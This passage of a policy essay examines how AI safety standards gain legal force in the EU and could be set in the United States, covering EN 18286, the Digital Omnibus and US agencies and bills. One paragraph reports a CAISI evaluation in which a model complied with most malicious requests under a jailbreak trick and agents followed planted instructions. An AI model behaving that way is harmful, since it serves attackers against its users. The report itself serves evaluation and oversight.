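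A standard could also include requirements that don't depend on predicting what the model will do. Nannini and colleagues emphasise limiting an agent's privileges through controls outside the model. If the refund agent has no password for the payroll system and no way to obtain one, it can't pay a salary, however it interprets an email. Like the cap on the insulin pump's dose, this restriction is easier to check than the model's judgement.

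A standard could require developers to use test environments with no route to the internet, and to have a separate team look for one. It could require them to release a new agent to a small group of users first, with few permissions and with staff who watch the logs and can shut it down. Failures will still happen, so the standard could also set a deadline for reporting them.

These controls make agents less useful. An agent without internet access can't book a flight, and one that asks permission for every step saves its user little time. A standard could therefore require stricter controls where an agent could do more damage. The refund agent might issue a €50 refund on its own but need a person's approval for one of €5,000.

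## How does the European Union give standards legal force?

Standards in the European Union are usually voluntary, but the law presumes that a company following them has met the legal duties they cover. EU law states those duties broadly, and private bodies write the technical detail in the standards. Many EU product laws have worked this way since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, and the AI Act does too.

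### From legal duty to presumption

The broad duties are known as essential requirements. For high-risk AI systems they are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and Article 17 adds the duty on quality management that EN 18286 supports. EN 18286 was the first AI standard to get through the whole procedure:

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | 2023, with a new version in June 2025 |
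| Drafting | JTC 21, a committee of experts | Until autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments | From autumn 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Review and citation | European Commission | In effect from 14 October 2026 |

The date of the vote comes from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page, and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert.

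CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law, but don't draft or vote. The national bodies cast the final votes on a standard, so a company has no vote of its own even if its employees wrote much of the text.

The European Commission then checks the finished text against a checklist, which it described in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under this checklist, tests should be reproducible, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

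Some AI standards fit this checklist badly. EN 18286 mostly covers the company, though that is hard to avoid because Article 17 itself regulates the company. The draft on risk management will probably be a harder case, because it lets each provider set its own limit for acceptable risk, which seems to leave a lot of room for arbitrary choices.

If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Article 40 then creates the presumption of conformity, which puts the burden on public authorities to disprove compliance, according to the Commission's FAQ.

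Suppose an inspector suspects that the maker of a hiring program has poor control over its updates. If the maker has followed EN 18286, the inspector has to show what is wrong. Otherwise, the maker has to show that its own arrangements satisfy Article 17, which it may well do, but with more legal help.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers. EN 18286 has no test of whether the program ranks applicants accurately, so following it creates no presumption about accuracy. An inspector can also rebut the presumption with evidence. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it falls short, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

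### When a company can check its own system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment. Article 43 determines who carries it out. In some cases it must be a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to do these assessments. The EU amended these rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

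| System | Who checks it | What harmonised standards change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The provider | They give a presumption, but the provider can check itself without them |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body | The provider can check itself only if it has applied standards covering all the requirements |
| AI in medical devices | Whoever medical device law requires, often a notified body | They make the assessment easier |
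| AI in products whose makers may check themselves if they follow standards | The maker or a notified body | The maker keeps this option only if standards also cover all the AI requirements |

Common specifications, which the Commission can write itself, can take the place of harmonised standards in this table.

The maker of a hiring program therefore never needs an outside check before selling it. The maker examines its own quality management system and technical documents, and declares that the program complies. Authorities can investigate later, but by then employers may have used the program to reject thousands of applicants.

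Harmonised standards matter more for the maker of a face recognition system because applying them can let it avoid using a notified body. EN 18286 doesn't help much, because the maker would need standards for all the requirements on the system itself, such as accuracy and robustness. Until those standards exist, or the Commission writes a substitute, the maker has to use a notified body.

A full set of weak standards would protect the public less than having no standards, because makers of biometric systems could then check their own products against those standards. This makes the quality of the Commission's review especially important.

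The EU also needs enough notified bodies. The Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI inside them too, if they have shown they are competent to do so. They must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The rules for AI in products start about six months later, so slow decisions on those applications could leave makers waiting. The Omnibus also sorts the bodies' expertise by type of AI, with separate codes for systems that process images, for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including agents. This should stop a body with expertise only in image recognition from certifying a chatbot.

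A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans work similarly, but the FDA has to approve them, whereas the maker of a hiring program approves its own.

### If the standards don't arrive

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that is inadequate, for example because it doesn't deal sufficiently with fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time.

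Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are slightly more binding, since a provider that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

The standards bodies missed their deadlines, but the European Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21, whose standards reflect agreement between industry and other groups, and to fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

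A few dozen Commission officials would struggle to write ten standards for every kind of high-risk AI, but the Commission wouldn't have to replace all of them. It could write specifications for the questions that a technical committee is least suited to answer, such as how much a hiring program's error rates may differ between men and women. Guidance could cover the same question, but following it wouldn't create a presumption of conformity.

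### Missed deadlines and the fast track

The Commission's original request set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed it, and then missed a second one in August.

The problems were already visible in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found fault with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together. These basic matters were still unsettled two months before the deadline. Companies were due to comply with the rules for most high-risk systems by August 2026, and would have needed time to adapt once the standards were ready.

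In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then see "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry on a draft went well, there would be no formal vote, and any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard.

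The package drew protests, and the last of these measures is the hardest to defend. Suppose a disability group points out during the enquiry that a draft has no test for applicants who use speech software. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the version that gains legal force will still lack the test, and the group will have to wait for the next version.

CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that it had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms. It said it had to balance inclusiveness against timely delivery. The enquiry also stayed open to everyone, and a draft that failed it would still go to the vote. The concern about timing was reasonable, because late standards might have left companies with legal duties and no agreed way of meeting them. But the EU could also solve that problem by delaying the duties, which it did nine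 months later.

EN 18286 seems to have had a formal vote after all, since CEN's project page records one. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported in February that work on the standards had sped up significantly since December. It also described a planned technical report on how the standards fit together, which would address one of the weaknesses the officials had found a year earlier.

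### The Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for listed uses such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council gave the late standards as one of the main reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

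The Commission had proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than these dates. The final version has only the fixed dates. That is probably better, because the proposal would have given anyone who wanted to postpone the rules a reason to slow down the committee. The disadvantage is that the duties will start in December 2027 even if most of the standards are still missing.

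The exemption for older systems may matter as much as the delay. If a provider sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly. But the rule gives a company a reason to launch before the deadline. It may also give the company a reason to put off a significant change, even one that would make the product safer, because the changed product would have to meet all the new requirements.

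The Omnibus is also meant to reduce overlap between the AI Act and other product laws. The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with both at once. By August 2027, it must also specify which of the Act's duties it can limit because another product law already gives at least equal protection. A medical device maker, for example, might then be able to follow one set of rules on risk management.

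### Why machinery left the high-risk rules

The Omnibus changed the rules for machinery more drastically. Under the original Act, a robot arm with an AI camera that stops it when a person comes near could have been subject to both the machinery rules and the high-risk AI rules. Machinery is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

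Manufacturers argued that the two laws would make them do the same work twice. The robot maker already has to identify hazards, reduce them and document the result. Under the AI Act it would have had to consider many of the same hazards again, possibly with a different standard and assessor. The European Parliament and Council accepted that the two laws "might lead to overlaps".

The argument that the Act duplicated other laws was weaker than it sounds. The Act already let companies combine its risk and quality management with the systems they had for those laws. It also covers problems that traditional machinery rules don't address in much detail, such as gaps in training data. If the camera rarely saw people in wheelchairs during training, a hazard analysis focused on the arm's speed and force could easily miss that gap.

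Trade unions objected to the change because the people at risk are mostly workers. The Commission's new requirements must give protection "consistent with" the Act and reflect its rules on system design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. If the Commission writes them well, the robot itself should be about as safe as under the original plan.

However, the list leaves out the Act's duties for deployers, which in a factory usually means the employer. Under Article 26, an employer has to tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and it has to put competent people in charge of overseeing the system. The AI Act will no longer impose these duties for the robot arm, although other workplace safety laws still apply to it. The unions' objection is strongest on this point. Employers keep these duties for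 software that monitors or evaluates workers, because that software remains high-risk in its own right.

The new process could also delay the requirements. Under the original Act, they would have applied automatically from a set date. Now the Commission has to write them first, and the Parliament or the Council can block them. Until separate standards exist for AI in machinery, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they meet the new requirements, so JTC 21's work will still be useful.

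### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission disagreed, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The questionnaire's "independents" could also include consultants with clients in the industry, which is why the campaign group wanted consultants to name their clients.

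Counting participants would be a poor measure of influence, because writing a standard takes years of meetings and a large company can pay several engineers to attend all of them. The EU funds four organisations to represent other interests. On average, it gives about €1.4 million a year to ANEC for consumers, €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €833,000 to ECOS for the environment and €366,000 to ETUC for workers. The total of about €4.2 million a year has to cover standards for every kind of product, not just AI.

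These groups do have some influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But the Commission acknowledges that the length of the process, the cost and a lack of specialist skills still hold such organisations back.

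The Commission also defends the role of industry, because companies know how the technology works and will be the main users of the standards. The campaign group had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, and it's right that a committee without them would probably write worse tests. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but not against disclosing them, since an engineer from a large AI company could still take part if the public knew who employed them.

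### Should engineers decide questions about rights?

Standards committees have long set technical requirements, such as how strong a lift cable must be, and the AI Act extends their work to discrimination and privacy. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making despite having little experience with fundamental rights.

An engineer is qualified to say how many test cases it takes to detect a five-point difference in a hiring program's error rates between two groups, but whether that difference is acceptable is a political and legal question.

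The Commission defends this system by saying that the law already contains the political decisions and that it will reject any standard that doesn't match them. This works where the law is specific, but where the Act says only that accuracy must be "appropriate" or risk "acceptable", the Commission has little to compare the standard with.

So far, the committee has mostly avoided such decisions by leaving them to each provider. If the Commission cited the risk management draft in that form, the law would presume that a company complied if it had followed the right steps to set its own limit. That seems worse than having the committee choose the limit in public, since everyone would at least know what the limit was.

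### Are harmonised standards part of the law?

Two rulings by the EU's highest court have made the standards bodies' private status harder to maintain.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began when the floors and walls of a Dublin building cracked because the crushed stone under them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for the stone. The Court held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard with its reference in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, from the request to the citation. It also held that the presumption of conformity didn't bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract.

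The second ruling concerned public access to standards. National standards bodies sell standards and hold the copyright, so people have often had to pay to read texts with legal effects. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

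The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. Since October 2026 that should include EN 18286. Requesting a copy is still less convenient than finding it on a public website. The Court also didn't decide whether a harmonised standard can have copyright protection. If everyone could read standards for free, the standards bodies would lose income that helps pay for writing them. Governments could replace that income, as they already pay to publish other laws.

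The European Commission argues that the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. This reading is reasonable, but it gives the public a right to see a standard only after the decisions about its content are over. The public enquiry lets people comment on a draft, but it doesn't show them who proposed a clause or what the committee rejected.

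### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), the European Commission told the campaign group that transparency was already a principle of the standards bodies' code of conduct. Under the same code, participants may not reveal who said what without permission.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked to inspect the European Commission's documents. CEN and CENELEC responded in an annex to the Commission's reply. They said that under their rules, working documents should stay within the organisations involved, but every draft goes through a public enquiry. They also said they had done more to inform the public about AI than was usual for other standards, with a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

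This is a fair answer to the charge that the whole process is secret, but not to the more specific complaint that outsiders can't read the minutes or see who the participants work for. In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest also required access to those documents. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

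The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the standards was meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

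The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act, and the Commission says the standards bodies' internal rules are for those bodies to decide. But the Commission has some leverage because it writes the standardisation requests. The current request already requires a report every six months that includes how well different groups are represented, and a future one could ask for a public list of participants and their employers. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, but they would give up the work.

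## How could the United States set AI safety standards?

The United States has no general product safety law for AI like the EU's, so standards would have to come from several sources. Some agencies can already write binding rules, but only for particular products. NIST knows a lot about testing AI but can't give companies orders. Congress could give a regulator broader powers, though by early December 2026 it had not agreed on a bill.

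| Route | Legal power | Speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Binding rules for consumer products | Usually years | Its powers may not cover software sold on its own |
| Agencies for medical devices and vehicles | Binding rules, recalls and, for many devices, approval before sale | Months for one product, years for a rule | Each agency covers a single field |
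| NIST and CAISI | None over companies | Months | Nobody has to follow their advice |
| The president | Voluntary agreements, with export controls in reserve | Days or weeks | The criteria are secret |
| Congress | Almost anything | Unpredictable | The parties disagree |
| States | Laws for companies that do business there | Often a year or two | Federal law could override them |
| Private certifiers | Only what customers, insurers or laws give them | Months | The companies they check usually pay them |

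### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which wrote the bicycle helmet rule, can set binding standards for most things people buy for their homes. But under the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must rely on a voluntary private standard instead of writing its own if following the private standard would remove or adequately reduce the risk and "substantial compliance" is likely.

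The Act gives no percentage for "substantial". If a private committee wrote a good standard for talking toys and companies with 90% of sales adopted it, the commission probably couldn't impose a mandatory standard, even if dozens of small online sellers ignored the private one. If those sellers had half the market, it could.

The Act also limits binding standards to performance requirements and requirements for warnings and instructions. The commission therefore couldn't use this power to make a toy company adopt a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. It would have to specify a result that the toy must reach, which most AI standards committees have avoided doing.

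Binding rules take a long time to make. OpenJurist's *15 USC 2058* requires the commission to publish the proposed text, any alternatives and a preliminary analysis of the effects, and then take comments. Before issuing the rule, the commission must find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. Petitioners asked in 2003 for a rule to prevent blade injuries from table saws, and the commission was still revising its proposal twenty years later.

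The commission would have trouble with the cost-benefit analysis for an AI toy rule. If testing cost the industry $3 million a year, the commission would have to estimate how many injuries the tests would prevent. In the PIRG tests described earlier, some toys gave dangerous answers, but nobody has counted how many children have been hurt as a result.

### The shortcut for infant products

Congress can remove most of these steps, as it did in 2008 for cribs, high chairs and other durable infant products. The law is named after Danny Keysar, a toddler who died at his childcare home when a previously recalled portable crib collapsed on him.

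The law requires the commission to assess the voluntary standard for each type of product, in consultation with consumer groups, manufacturers and independent engineers, according to CustomsMobile's *Standards and consumer registration of durable nursery products*. The commission must then issue a binding rule that is substantially the same as the voluntary standard or stricter. It does this through ordinary notice and comment, without the special findings on costs and burdens. Congress also required rules for at least two product types every six months.

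When the private body revises its standard, the new version becomes binding after 180 days unless the commission objects within the first 90 days.

The toy standard, ASTM F963, has a similar mechanism. If ASTM's committee added a test for what a talking toy tells a child, the test could become law about six months later without a new act of Congress. That is probably the fastest existing route to a binding American standard for any AI product. However, the committee includes toymakers and works by consensus, so the delay might occur there instead of at the agency.

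### Is software a consumer product?

The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as an "article" that people use at home, at school or in recreation. A toy with a chatbot inside is clearly an article. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has dealt with software in physical products before. In 2023 it announced a recall of about 300,000 Onewheel electric skateboards after four deaths. The remedy for the newer models was a software update that warned riders when the board was near its limits.

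It is much less clear whether an app on its own is an article. Software has no physical form, and Congress wrote the definition in 1972 with objects in mind. A company that received an order about its chatbot would almost certainly challenge the order in court.

The second difficulty is the type of harm, since the Act covers risks of death, personal injury, and serious or frequent illness. If a plush bunny talks about sex, the harm may not count as an injury, even though the bunny is a consumer product. A chatbot that encourages suicide does create a risk of death, but it may not be a consumer product. The commission's powers are therefore clearest for a fairly narrow group of cases, such as a toy that tells a three-year-old where to find the bleach.

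The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against apps without this difficulty over definitions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. But it mostly works through investigations and lawsuits, and has little experience writing technical safety standards.

### The commission's condition in 2026

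The CPSC's leadership has also been unstable for the past two years. Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* reports that President Trump removed its three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. One of the two remaining Republicans, Douglas Dziak, left that August, leaving Acting Chairman Peter Feldman to run the agency alone for about a year.

Just before Dziak left, he and Feldman voted to give the chairman nearly all of the commission's powers, including the power to publish final rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC* (2025). Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*, written while Feldman was still the only commissioner, notes that no court had addressed whether this arrangement was legal. A company could therefore try to overturn even a sound rule from that period by arguing that the arrangement was illegal.

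The commission regained its quorum on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, as CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced. The commission could easily lose its quorum again. Feldman's term ended in October 2026, and he can stay for at most another year without a new appointment. If he left and nobody replaced him, the other two could act as a quorum for only six months.

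The agency is also less independent than it was. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of such agencies from dismissal. Feldman welcomed the ruling in CPSC's *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision* (2026). The commission is now unlikely to write an AI rule that the White House opposes, though it could probably move faster on one that the White House wants.

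The CPSC still writes rules. In August 2025 Feldman announced final standards for neck floats and water bead toys, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*. Both products had caused physical injuries that doctors could recognise and count.

### Medical devices and vehicles

The FDA has more power over medical devices than the CPSC has over toys, because it can keep many devices off the market until the maker shows they are safe and effective. It also relies heavily on private standards. It publishes a list of those it recognises, and a maker can declare that its device conforms to one of them instead of submitting some of the test data. This is the closest American equivalent to the EU's presumption of conformity. The FDA has used its existing powers to authorise more than 1,000 devices that contain AI, and to approve some future changes to such devices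 in advance through the change control plans described earlier.

The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, but the same chatbot sold as a friend probably isn't, even if many lonely and depressed people use it for comfort. A strict device standard could therefore push companies to change their marketing rather than the product.

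For vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets binding standards, and carmakers certify that their vehicles meet them. The law requires these standards to be practicable and to use objective terms, so a rule like "the car must drive carefully" wouldn't qualify.

NHTSA has written this kind of standard for software. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and to detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. The rule doesn't specify whether the car must use a neural network, radar or both. In this respect it is much closer to the helmet rule than to any of the European AI drafts.

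It was also slow. Congress ordered the rule in November 2021, NHTSA finished it in 2024, and carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. An AI model released in 2021 would be several generations out of date by then. Braking is only a small part of driving, and NHTSA has no standard for how well a driverless car must handle the rest.

For those other problems, the agency relies on recalls. It can require a carmaker to fix a safety defect even where no standard exists, as with the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. This power is fast and flexible, but somebody usually has to notice a failure on the road first.

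### NIST and its AI centre

NIST has no power to regulate companies. It writes guidance, develops measurement methods and helps private committees write standards. Its AI centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in June 2025. CAISI tests models, often under voluntary agreements with their developers.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. A buyer can use this kind of evaluation to see which model is safer, but CAISI didn't set a limit that a model has to meet.

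NIST's other recent work is mostly about how to test. In January 2026 it released a draft guide to running automated benchmarks on language models, including how to choose a benchmark that fits the question and how to report uncertainty in the result. In February, CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and how they identify themselves to other systems.

NIST is also trying to speed up the committees. Under a pilot project called "zero drafts", it collects public comments, writes a first version of a standard and hands it to a standards body to finish. In 2025 it published outlines of two drafts, one on testing AI and one on documenting datasets and models. Starting from a complete text should save a committee some time, but its members will still have to settle the disagreements that make consensus slow.

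NIST's documents become binding when another body requires their use. A federal agency can write one into a contract, and several states mention the AI Risk Management Framework in their laws. But the framework contains few clauses that an inspector could mark as passed or failed, so a law requiring it may produce a lot of paperwork and little change in the products.

The lack of power has one advantage, because a company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a centre that can't fine it. Several bills now before Congress would turn CAISI or a similar body into a regulator, and its relationship with developers would change once it could block their products.

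### Early access to the strongest models

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

It soon looked less voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

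This argument is persuasive for the largest developers. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to act and suffers if it acts without it. After watching a competitor lose its best products for 19 days, a developer would be reckless to treat the government's requests as optional. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a new bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does.

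However, the evidence consists mainly of two cases from the system's first weeks, and nobody outside the government knows how many models it has examined without objecting. A smaller developer may also never hear from the government.

In some ways the arrangement is worse than a formal licence. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA expects and can appeal a rejection. By November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about how its AI framework works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

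Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of test questions about biological weapons would help people trying to build them. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the categories of risk, the procedure and the general level of capability that leads to a restriction. Without this published information, developers can't design their models to pass, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies alike.

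The system is very fast, faster than any other route here, but it covers only risks that interest the national security agencies. There is no evidence that it would stop a chatbot that was bad for teenagers but posed no national security risk.

### The Senate draft

In autumn 2026, a small group of senators tried to give federal oversight a firmer legal basis. The main negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described their proposal, based on conversations with Senate aides and others involved.

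It had three main elements. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

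The duty of care is as broad as an essential requirement in EU law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that, under one version, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Without a standard, neither the secretary nor the developers would know in advance what counts as proof. The secretary would probably turn to NIST's guidance, which would then matter much more than NIST intended.

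Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed most about who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The laboratories are a sensible choice for those risks because they already have people with security clearances who understand nuclear and biological weapons, but they have no special expertise in hiring software or companion apps.

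The override of state law was the other difficult point. The examples aides gave suggest that it would have been fairly narrow and that California's rules on children and chatbots would have survived. But much depends on the wording, which the negotiators had not published. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for federal rules that states could add to. They also wanted the government, not AI companies, to set the standards.

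By the end of September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### The December bills

Three other bills had overtaken the draft by early December. Hashim and colleagues call them the serious proposals on advanced AI, and all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

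| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards and block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | Block a dangerous model, but not set binding standards |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to a product safety law for advanced models, since the government would both write the standards and check the results. CAISI could also make companies set and follow limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow. But most of the bill's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which would be the middle of 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

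None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. That is a large change from June, when Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, also set uniform national rules to keep requirements from varying by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version lets states set stronger rules, but Obernolte has not signed on to it.

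The industry's argument for one national rule is reasonable where state requirements conflict. If California required developers to keep a type of record and New York required them to delete it, no company could obey both. If one state's rule is only stricter than another's, a company can follow the stricter one everywhere. Most current state laws on advanced models are similar enough that differences in strictness are more common than conflicts.

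Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and it is still a discussion draft. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### State laws that point to standards

Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares three ways states have used outside standards: requiring companies to disclose whether they follow them, requiring companies to take them into account, and rewarding companies that follow them. Texas uses the third approach, which shields companies from some legal claims.

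California and New York rely on disclosure. Fryc reports that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish whether and how far they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they handle such standards.

A developer could comply with California's disclosure requirement by writing that it has considered ISO/IEC 42001 but doesn't use it for most purposes. Disclosure still has some value because customers and journalists can compare companies' answers, and a company that says it follows a standard gives outsiders a claim to check. The law doesn't penalize weak commitments, but it does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks, so a company that breaks its commitments can face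 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Montana goes further, but only for companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, such as a power plant. They must have a risk management framework that considers outside standards. Because the framework only has to consider them, a company could read a standard, reject most of it and still comply.

Colorado's original AI Act went further, requiring deployers of high-risk systems to have a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable document. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards. A New York bill would let the state's attorney general decide which standards qualify. This would solve a problem that most of the other laws leave open, which is that a phrase such as "nationally recognised standard" encourages companies to choose the easiest one.

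States can act quickly, and a rule in California affects most large AI companies because they are based there or sell there. But states have few experts who could write a technical standard, so they use documents written by others, mostly management-system standards or guidance. A developer can therefore meet all of these state requirements without its model passing any test.

The federal government could also pre-empt state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a lawsuit or a new act of Congress could.

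### Private certifiers

Private certification has a long history in the United States. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical equipment in 1894, when faulty wiring was causing fires and insurers wanted to know which products were safe. Its commercial successor, UL Solutions, tests products and licenses manufacturers to use the UL mark. A related non-profit publishes standards such as UL 4600 for driverless vehicles.

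UL Solutions now also certifies products that contain AI, using UL 3115. This is an "outline of investigation", a type of document the company can write before a committee has agreed on a full standard. Certification can therefore start quickly, but the same company writes the requirements and sells the test.

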